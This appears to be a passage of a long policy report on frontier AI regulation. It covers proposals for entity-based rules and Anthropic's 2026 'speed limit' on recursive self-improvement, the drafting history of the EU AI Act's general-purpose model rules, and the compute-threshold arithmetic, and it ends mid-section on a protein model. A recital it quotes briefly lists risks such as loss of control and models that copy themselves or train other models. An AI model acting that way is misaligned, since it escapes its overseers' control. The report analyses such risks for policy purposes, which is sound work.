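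Howard proposes publishing models openly instead, so that many more experts can find threats and build defences. This is plausible for computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. The white paper accepts that AI could help defenders more than attackers there, if defenders use it well. Howard's argument is less plausible for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch. Open publication also cannot be reversed if it proves to be a mistake.

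### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should put less emphasis on both uses and models when regulating frontier AI. Under their approach, whether the rules apply would depend mainly on a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules partly because of the burden. These rules can apply to every business that uses AI, while rules for frontier developers apply to a handful of companies, although supporters often present use-based rules as the lighter option. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed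 an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. The same could have applied to a manager who drafted a job description with a chatbot.

That much paperwork would lead some companies not to adopt AI at all and others to leave every decision about it to senior management. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general technology pays off mainly through wide and creative use. This complicates Perault's case for start-ups. An ambitious use-based law could hurt them more than a law on frontier development, because many more start-ups build on other companies' models than train their own frontier models. Perault avoids this problem only by relying mostly on existing laws.

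Texas's HB 1709 is an extreme example, however. The EU AI Act exempts many minor tasks that the bill might have covered, including some software that writes job descriptions. This flexibility requires long guidance on where the exemption ends, and that guidance is unfinished. Use-based rules can be reasonably light, but someone has to decide thousands of borderline cases.

The objection to model-based rules is that they are badly targeted. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's capabilities, and that other triggers for regulation would have problems too. If a law applied only to models with a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A law that required a report for every new model would have to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models.

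Models may also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. Hundreds of small models working together might also do more damage than one large model, even if each is too small for the law to cover.

Under an entity-based law, the company could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, so nobody would need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and the tests it had used to look for them. It would also have to report big decisions made between reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

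Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties that an entity-based law could impose, without choosing among them. The mildest law would only require the company to publish information. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for risky decisions. Under the strictest, the government would supervise AI laboratories as it does nuclear power plants, with site licences and constant inspections. An entity-based law could therefore include the licensing that Howard opposes.

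Companies might try to evade such a law by splitting their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan sensibly reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to disguise one would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that the law would cover too few companies, because dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend far less than the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which is close to what Howard proposed for DNA printers.

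Spending is also hard to define. The sample threshold of $1 billion a year applies to spending on research aimed at broad, human-like abilities, so a company could dispute which salaries and data centres count. But accountants are used to such disputes, and a regulator can probably settle them more easily than disputes about how dangerous a model is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes narrow systems that perform specific tasks, so it is compatible with the rules for hiring tools. A law could regulate CV-screening tools by their use and frontier developers as companies.

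### Slowing development down

By 2026 some leading developers were asking for stricter rules. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator.

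In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US federal law based on five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article that summarises them:

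| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees |
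| Speed limit | The company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Above certain levels of capability, a company may not train or release a model unless its safety and security have improved to match |

The plan combines entity-based and development-based regulation. The duties apply to companies because they are at the frontier, but many of those duties concern particular models. The idea of embedded evaluators comes from bank supervision, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also use as a precedent. The power to block training goes beyond anything the 2023 white paper firmly recommended.

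The speed limit, the most unusual part, addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, people have less and less time to test a model before it helps build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives some evidence that this has begun. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei wrote that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might soon be able to. In 2023, Howard cited the same feedback loop as a reason to fear that companies with full access to the best models would leave everyone else behind.

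Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment that it may extend. During the wait, it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work may continue.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and argues that developers have to stop. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h will not save you. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the longer waits that Amodei recommends would total roughly 12 to 18 months.

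Even those totals are probably too high, because the developer can keep using its previous model for research during each wait. It could also argue that an experiment counts as safety work, or release many small upgrades so that no single model is "significantly more capable". Smaller steps might be an improvement, since the 2023 white paper listed avoiding large jumps in capability among possible stricter standards. Still, the waiting period seems more useful for guaranteeing time for testing than for slowing the whole field.

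Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that this position assumes careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If so, a few extra months per model generation could be valuable. But if nobody knows how to control a much more capable model, the extra months only postpone the problem, unless researchers use them to learn how.

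On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits. They want developers to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Parekh mentions that OpenAI has a new measure of capability called perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

A capability limit depends much more on measurement than a waiting period does. A regulator enforcing a waiting period mainly has to know whether a model is clearly better than the last one, but a capability limit requires a measure that tracks what makes a model dangerous. Perplexity may be a poor measure, because a model could become far better at hacking, for example, without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text. Amodei's fifth principle also requires capability thresholds, so it has the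 same problem.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, usually by keeping competitors out. Perault made a milder version of the argument on behalf of start-ups, and Howard warned that a licensing board would be an obvious target for capture.

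Some people who want strict rules share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

A rule can reduce risk and also help the company that proposed it, so a proposed law's effects are a better guide to whether it is good than the company's motives. A law written to benefit established companies would probably protect them from lawsuits, impose costs on smaller rivals and override stricter laws elsewhere.

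By this test, a draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October 2026 looks worse than the November essay. Sacks objected that it classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He expected this to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law. For this reason, Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, even though he generally wants stricter regulation than Anthropic does (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

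The November essay is less favourable to Anthropic. It would let states go further in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. The waiting period most disadvantages the developer with the best model, because that developer has the most to gain from using its model immediately. Audits and embedded evaluators could still favour the largest companies, since they would be a greater burden for a competitor that had only just reached the frontier.

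Sacks made a different argument in September: companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic has slowed down somewhat without a law. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

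But Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. Leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits 90 days on its own could lose its lead. A critic might call the shorter wait hypocritical, but it also shows why voluntary restraint is likely to remain limited. A common rule would remove much of that disadvantage among US companies, but not relative to China, which Amodei wants to hold back through export controls.

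The two sides are closer on the law's scope than the accusation suggests. Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, and Amodei's November plan is meant to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would still have to agree on how a law should identify those companies.

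## How general-purpose models entered the Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, but the final law has a chapter on them. In between, the Council first left these models out and then treated them as potential high-risk systems, while Parliament proposed separate duties for their developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with a code of conduct. The Council restricted access to many of the drafts at the time, but they have since become public, so readers can follow the changes between drafts.

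### The gap in the Commission's proposal

When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for less than a year. This large language model could write advertisements, answer questions and summarise documents. It had no single intended purpose, but the proposal's strictest duties depended on a system's intended purpose. If another firm built a CV-screening tool on GPT-3, the tool would be high-risk, but it was unclear what OpenAI would have to do.

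When the Commission invited comments, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, most of whom worked at the University of Cambridge, sent *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* in August 2021. They could not tell from the proposal whether a company that adapts a general language model to make legal or medical decisions had to meet the high-risk requirements, or whether the model's developer did. They expected loopholes and urged the Commission to deal with such uses "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

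The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, had raised a similar objection a few days earlier. *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (Brakel, 2021) predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". It recommended that providers assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses instead of a limited set of stated purposes.

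Both recommendations still concerned uses. The Cambridge group wanted to regulate high-risk uses of general systems, and the institute wanted providers to consider more uses. The Cambridge group also wanted the Commission to be able to add systems to the high-risk list if they could seriously harm society, even when the harm to any one person was negligible. This came closer to what the Act now calls systemic risk. Their example was a digital assistant that promotes some products or ideologies over others. Each user might hardly notice, but the combined effect could distort markets and democracies.

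### Slovenia leaves general-purpose systems out

National governments take turns holding the presidency of the Council of the EU for six months, and the presidency writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia held it in late 2021. The Council's *Progress report* (2021) explains that a general-purpose system may end up inside another company's product, and that the system's developer may have little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law.

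Slovenia therefore proposed a new Article 52a. Selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who offered it under their own name for a regulated purpose would become the provider, with all the duties that follow. So would anyone who built it, even unmodified, into a product with such a purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

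This was the most consistent version of the use-based approach, and it settled the question Clarke and colleagues had raised entirely in the model developer's favour. In the GPT-3 example, the software firm would have had all the high-risk duties and OpenAI none. The firm would have had to examine the training data for bias, although only OpenAI had the data.

### France replaces "intended purpose" with "possible use"

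The main objection to Article 52a was that it gave the duties to companies that could not fulfil them. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) cites a warning by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI expected the burden to fall on small businesses and start-ups, some of which might find it technically impossible to comply. Most general-purpose systems came from large American companies, so European firms would have been responsible for technology they could not inspect.

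The institute also argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example, which might reappear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. It made more sense for the developer to correct such a bias once than for every customer to look for it separately. The institute proposed having an outside body check general-purpose systems before release and allowing several companies to count as providers of the same system.

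France held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022. On 13 May, its *Text de compromis de la présidence* (Council of the EU, 2022) deleted Article 52a and proposed Articles 4a to 4c instead. Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The provider would have to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. France left out the requirements for automatic logs and human oversight, perhaps because these depend most on the finished product.

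Under Article 4b, providers had to read any reference to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk requirements as meaning its possible high-risk uses. This kept the Act's list of high-risk uses but made the developer responsible before anyone had chosen one. OpenAI would have had to consider that customers might use GPT-3 to rank job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims. It would also have had to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply. But unlike the Future of Life Institute, France would have let providers assess their own systems.

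Article 4c exempted a provider from the duties in Article 4b if its instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act. France also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

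The conditions in Article 4c would have been hard to apply to a language model. A developer can easily guess that some recruiter will paste CVs into its model, so on a strict reading hardly any developer could have used the exclusion. On a lenient reading, a sentence in the terms of service would have been enough to qualify for it, and Article 4b would have covered almost no one. Much the same difficulty arises with general chatbots under the Commission's 2026 guidelines on high-risk systems.

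### A Council position that predates ChatGPT

The Czech Republic, which took over the presidency in July 2022, kept the structure of the French text but postponed its effect. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed regulation that the Commission drafts and representatives of the member states vote on. The Commission would have had up to 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt it, after consulting the public and assessing the impact. According to the Council's summary, national governments would keep "the final say" on how the requirements applied.

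The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved this text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December. The Council's decision to include general-purpose systems was therefore not a response to ChatGPT. But the Council had mainly agreed that some requirements should apply to these systems, and left the Commission to work out later what they would be.

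The definition of a general-purpose system was also very broad, listing image recognition, speech recognition and translation among the "generally applicable functions" that such systems perform. Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out in November that most of the debate was about advanced models such as GPT-3, while the definition also covered much more ordinary ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already selling access to pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting objects in pictures. Mozilla worried that small companies adapting these models would bear most of the compliance costs.

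BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected from the opposite side, saying that broad rules for general-purpose AI defied the logic of the Act's risk-based approach. Rules for models can be risk-based too, but BusinessEurope had a point about this text, which covered systems because they were versatile, whether or not they were especially dangerous. The final definition is narrower.

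### Parliament turns to foundation models

Parliament took longer. Its committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but the full chamber did not adopt its position until 14 June. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than six months.

Parliament's amendments included Article 28b, on "foundation models", then a common term among researchers for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks during development, check their data sources, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

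The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) compares the Council's position with Parliament's. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted rules that applied to the models themselves, before anyone built them into a system. Parliament also wrote the requirements into the Act instead of leaving them to the Commission. Under Parliament's Article 28b, OpenAI would have had duties for GPT-3 even if it had forbidden every high-risk use and every customer had complied.

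Some of the experts who pressed for such rules had begun their work before ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* reports on a 2023 policy brief. One of the experts, Khan, argued that lawmakers who look only at the application miss earlier decisions that can cause harm. One such decision is the choice of training data, which a company that buys access to a finished model cannot change. This argument for regulating development applies to biased models of any size, not only to extremely powerful ones.

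Article 28b accordingly covered foundation models in general, without a special class for the most capable ones. That class took shape in the trilogue.

### France, Germany and Italy object

Negotiators first made progress on a graduated approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Spain, which then held the presidency, met resistance in November from France, Germany and Italy. The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, less than three weeks before the last round of talks.

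Rinke's Reuters article, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, reports that the paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms". Developers would have to write model cards describing a model's capabilities and limits. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that the governments wanted no sanctions at first. They justified this by arguing that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as ...".

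That was a fair description of the Commission's 2021 proposal. It was less accurate about the Council's position, which all three governments had supported in December 2022 and which would have put duties on the providers of general-purpose systems. The governments could reply that Article 4b applied only because of possible high-risk uses, whereas Parliament wanted to regulate models regardless of use. The two approaches do differ, but both would have given developers binding duties before anyone had applied their technology, and the joint paper gave up those duties for foundation models.

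Taylor Wessing attributes the change of course to pressure from the governments' domestic AI companies. The best-known European developers of large language models at the time were Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Rules for foundation models would have applied directly to these companies, while rules for applications would have applied mostly to their customers. Compliance costs are also a greater burden for young companies.

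But European firms had different interests here. Many more of them build on other companies' models than train their own. Those firms needed information that only the models' developers had, and a voluntary code without sanctions would have given them little power to obtain it. The Future of Life Institute and Mozilla had described this problem in 2022, and the joint paper's distinction between technology and application did not solve it.

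The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the stricter class for powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that this text became the basis for further talks. The firm also warned that the dispute could endanger the entire Act. Parliament had voted for binding requirements by a large majority, so a code of conduct alone was unlikely to secure a deal.

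### Eight days of redrafting

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the governments a compromise that merged elements of both positions. It replaced Parliament's "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and added a class of such models with systemic risk. A revised version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, followed on 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. The two texts differ in several important ways:

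| Subject | Draft of 28 November | Version of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class | A factor for the Commission to consider, listed in an annex |
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks after the model meets the conditions | Also once it becomes known that the model will meet them |
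| Systemic risks that the provider must assess | Those from release or use | Also those from development |
| Testing | All providers evaluate their models | Only providers of models with systemic risk, who must also try to make the model misbehave |
| Research before release | Excluded in the definition of a general-purpose model | No exclusion in the definition |

Overall, the changes made the rules lighter for ordinary models and stricter for the most capable ones. The later version also moved the rules on labelling AI-generated content out of the chapter on models and required providers of models with systemic risk to track energy consumption.

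The presidency's original threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a month earlier. It was probably higher than the training compute of any model then on the market, so the special class might have started out empty. The version of 6 December contains no explanation for the lower figure. A tenfold reduction clearly brings in more models, but it doesn't show whether compute is a good way to select them.

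The change to the user threshold altered the purpose of the class. Under the November draft, a model could have faced the same duties for being popular as for being exceptionally capable, a little like the EU's rules for very large online platforms. Even a cheap and fairly weak model could have qualified by having 10,000 business customers. In December, capability became the main test, although the Commission could still take the number of users into account.

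Two small additions extended the law to earlier stages of a model's life. A provider now had to assess risks that stem from "development", and it had to notify the Commission when it learned that a model would cross the threshold. Because of the second addition, notice may be due before a model exists. A new recital stated that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model" and listed dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. These are much closer to the risks described in the 2023 white paper on frontier AI than to the hiring and credit decisions in the original proposal.

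The November draft also contained a rule for systems built on these models. If deployers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to list the high-risk uses for which it was suitable and meet an adapted set of high-risk requirements. According to a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude such uses would need both a warning and technical safeguards, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. The rule would have largely closed the gap for a chatbot that ranks CVs, but the final law has no equivalent.

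### What each side got

Negotiators announced a political deal on 9 December 2023. The final law kept the 10^25 threshold, the separate treatment of models with systemic risk and the reference to risks from development. It also kept, in an annex, the presumption about 10,000 business users. Parliament got binding requirements for models, though fewer for ordinary models than it had voted for in June.

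The three governments got part of what they wanted. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that industry helps to write. The version of 6 December already limited this self-regulation by letting the Commission impose its own rules if no adequate code was ready in time. The governments had also asked for no sanctions initially, and the Act's timetable came close to that, because the Commission could not issue fines during the first year that the duties applied.

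The Council gained less control over the details than it had sought in 2022. The Spanish presidency wanted to keep implementing acts, which give national governments a strong role, but expected to make concessions to Parliament. In the version of 6 December, the Commission could change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which either Parliament or the Council can block.

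Regulating models separately from uses also changed who would enforce the law. The November draft left AI systems to national authorities but proposed a central AI Office for models. The presidency described the office as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

### The exclusion that disappeared and came back

The text was still unsettled, including on research. Slovenia's 2021 draft excluded systems used solely for research and development from the Act. The Council's 2022 position went further and excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems". Excluding research caused few problems while the Act mainly regulated finished products. For example, the Lyon firm's experiments with an unfinished CV-screening tool do little harm to applicants if no employer uses the results.

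The draft of 28 November applied the same idea to models. Its definition ended by stating that research, development and prototyping before release "are not covered". The 6 December text omitted that sentence and added risks from development to those a provider had to assess. Together, the two changes look like a decision to regulate frontier development directly, although removing the sentence would not necessarily have brought all laboratory work under the Act, because Article 2 contained a separate general exclusion for research.

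Article 3(63) of the final law restored the exclusion, leaving out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. This differs slightly from November's wording, which excluded those activities instead of the models being used for them. Article 55 still requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from development.

The two provisions are hard to reconcile if a model causes damage during a test and never reaches the market. The agent break-ins of 2026 made this a practical dispute.

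### Haste or a known gap

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, blames haste after ChatGPT for the late addition of model rules. The texts from the last weeks of 2023 support this. Drafters cut a central threshold by a factor of ten in eight days, and removed an important exclusion from the definition before restoring it. In the version of 6 December, point (b) of the classification article is circular. It refers to a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", because the drafters had deleted the old point (b), on the number of users, without correcting the reference.

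Lawmakers also did less preparation for the rules on general-purpose models than for the rest of the Act. The Commission had published an impact assessment of its rules for high-risk systems in 2021. The Council's 2022 position would have required a detailed assessment before any rules applied to general-purpose systems. The December 2023 deal put the duties for models directly into the law without such an assessment.

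Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives a different account. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and took part in the lobbying as the contact person for its May 2022 paper. Uuk points out that the institute and others had identified the gap in August 2021, and argues that ChatGPT merely made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" and that lawmakers adapted their text as the technology changed. Uuk has an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but the dates are correct. The Council's ambassadors approved Article 4b twelve days before ChatGPT was released.

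Slovenia's Article 52a would have freed most developers of general-purpose AI from any duties. Slovenia had noticed the same gap as the critics but wanted to close it by making downstream companies responsible. Uuk's account treats the article as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own rules. This makes the process look more purposeful than it was, because knowing about the gap did not lead lawmakers to any particular solution.

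The gap also differed somewhat from the one the final law addresses. In 2021 and 2022 the argument was mostly about who should comply when someone uses a general system for a high-risk purpose. The duty to give downstream providers information about a model grew out of that argument, and Uuk's explanation fits it well. Mazzini's explanation better fits the duties for models with systemic risk, which respond mainly to dangerous capabilities, a concern that hardly appears in the Council's texts before late 2023. Even for those duties, negotiators had earlier work to build on, since the July 2023 white paper had already suggested using training compute to decide which models to regulate.

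The negotiators settled the rules for the most capable models in haste and left companies and courts with little explanation of why they chose a particular number or restored a particular exclusion. The Commission can at least change the number without a new law. The haste does not prove that the rules were a mistake, and France, Germany and Italy had several more months before the final votes in 2024 and accepted the text.

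## Which models count as posing systemic risk

The negotiators of the EU AI Act wanted in 2023 to place stricter duties on the most capable general-purpose models, but capability is hard to measure. They defined models with systemic risk by capability, used the number of training operations as a proxy, and gave the Commission the power to add models that the proxy misses. The rules are in Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII of the Act.

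### How a model enters the class

A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

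The computation threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model below it, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, still qualifies if it performs as well as the best models on the market, and its provider has to tell the Commission. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", and does not mention computation. But a provider below the threshold has little reason to come forward, so the threshold probably decides most cases in practice.

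According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model has high-impact capabilities or when it becomes clear that it will have them. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities. A developer could show that its model was expensive to train but does badly on tests of reasoning and programming. Showing that the model has few customers would probably not help. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classed as posing systemic risk.

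The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the Act's list of criteria that the Commission must consider. The first three concern size: the number of parameters, the training data, and the computation used, which the Commission may also judge from the cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. The rest cover the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users.

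The Commission can therefore consider a model's popularity, which is not part of the 10^25 presumption. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after at least six months and with new reasons. As worded, Article 52 offers this option only for models that the Commission designated. A provider that notified its model because of the 10^25 presumption can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the article provides for no later review if the model falls far behind its competitors.

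### The arithmetic

The usual estimate of training compute requires only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it was trained on.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

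Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has an estimated training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

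| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times as much |
| 111 billion | 15 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | About equal |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Just under two-thirds |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | One hundredth |

The 70-billion-parameter model would reach the compute threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens. Its developer could stop at 23 trillion and get almost the same model without the presumption that it poses systemic risk.

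Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training compute. Training a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the Act's threshold of 10^25, even though the model has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B.

Under Recital 111, the operations that count include all work before deployment that is meant to enhance the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks, counts if it happens before deployment. On this wording, tests that only measure the model don't count because they don't enhance it, and neither do the operations it later performs to answer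 customers' questions. A separate threshold, based on one-third of the original computation, applies to a company that modifies another firm's model.

The formula becomes less accurate when a developer does a lot of reinforcement learning, because the model generates long practice answers that may never be used to train it. The developer can instead calculate the total from its hardware use. For example, if it runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time, they perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days.

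### The lower line at 10^23

A model can be in the systemic-risk class only if it is a general-purpose model. The Act's definition of such models depends on "significant generality", and the Commission considers it impossible to say precisely which models have that, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. Under the "indicative criterion" in the July 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model must have been trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

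The figure of 10^23 operations comes from Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. To turn this into a number of operations, the Commission's experts looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The figure is a round number within that almost ninefold range.

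The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier working paper suggested a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after a public consultation. This spared the makers of many small models from the documentation and copyright duties, but it did not affect the systemic-risk class, whose threshold is a hundred times higher than the raised one.

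The Commission calls the lower test indicative because it can be wrong in either direction. A model that passes both parts is not general-purpose if it can only generate song lyrics competently, and a sufficiently versatile model may qualify even if it fails the test. Technology's Legal Edge notes that smaller, more efficient versions of models still count as general-purpose if the larger models they came from met the test.

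### A protein model outside both lines

ESM3 is a family of models that the company EvolutionaryScale trained on proteins. A user enters part of a protein's chemical sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins for vaccines and other treatments, but someone might also use it to help design a biological weapon.

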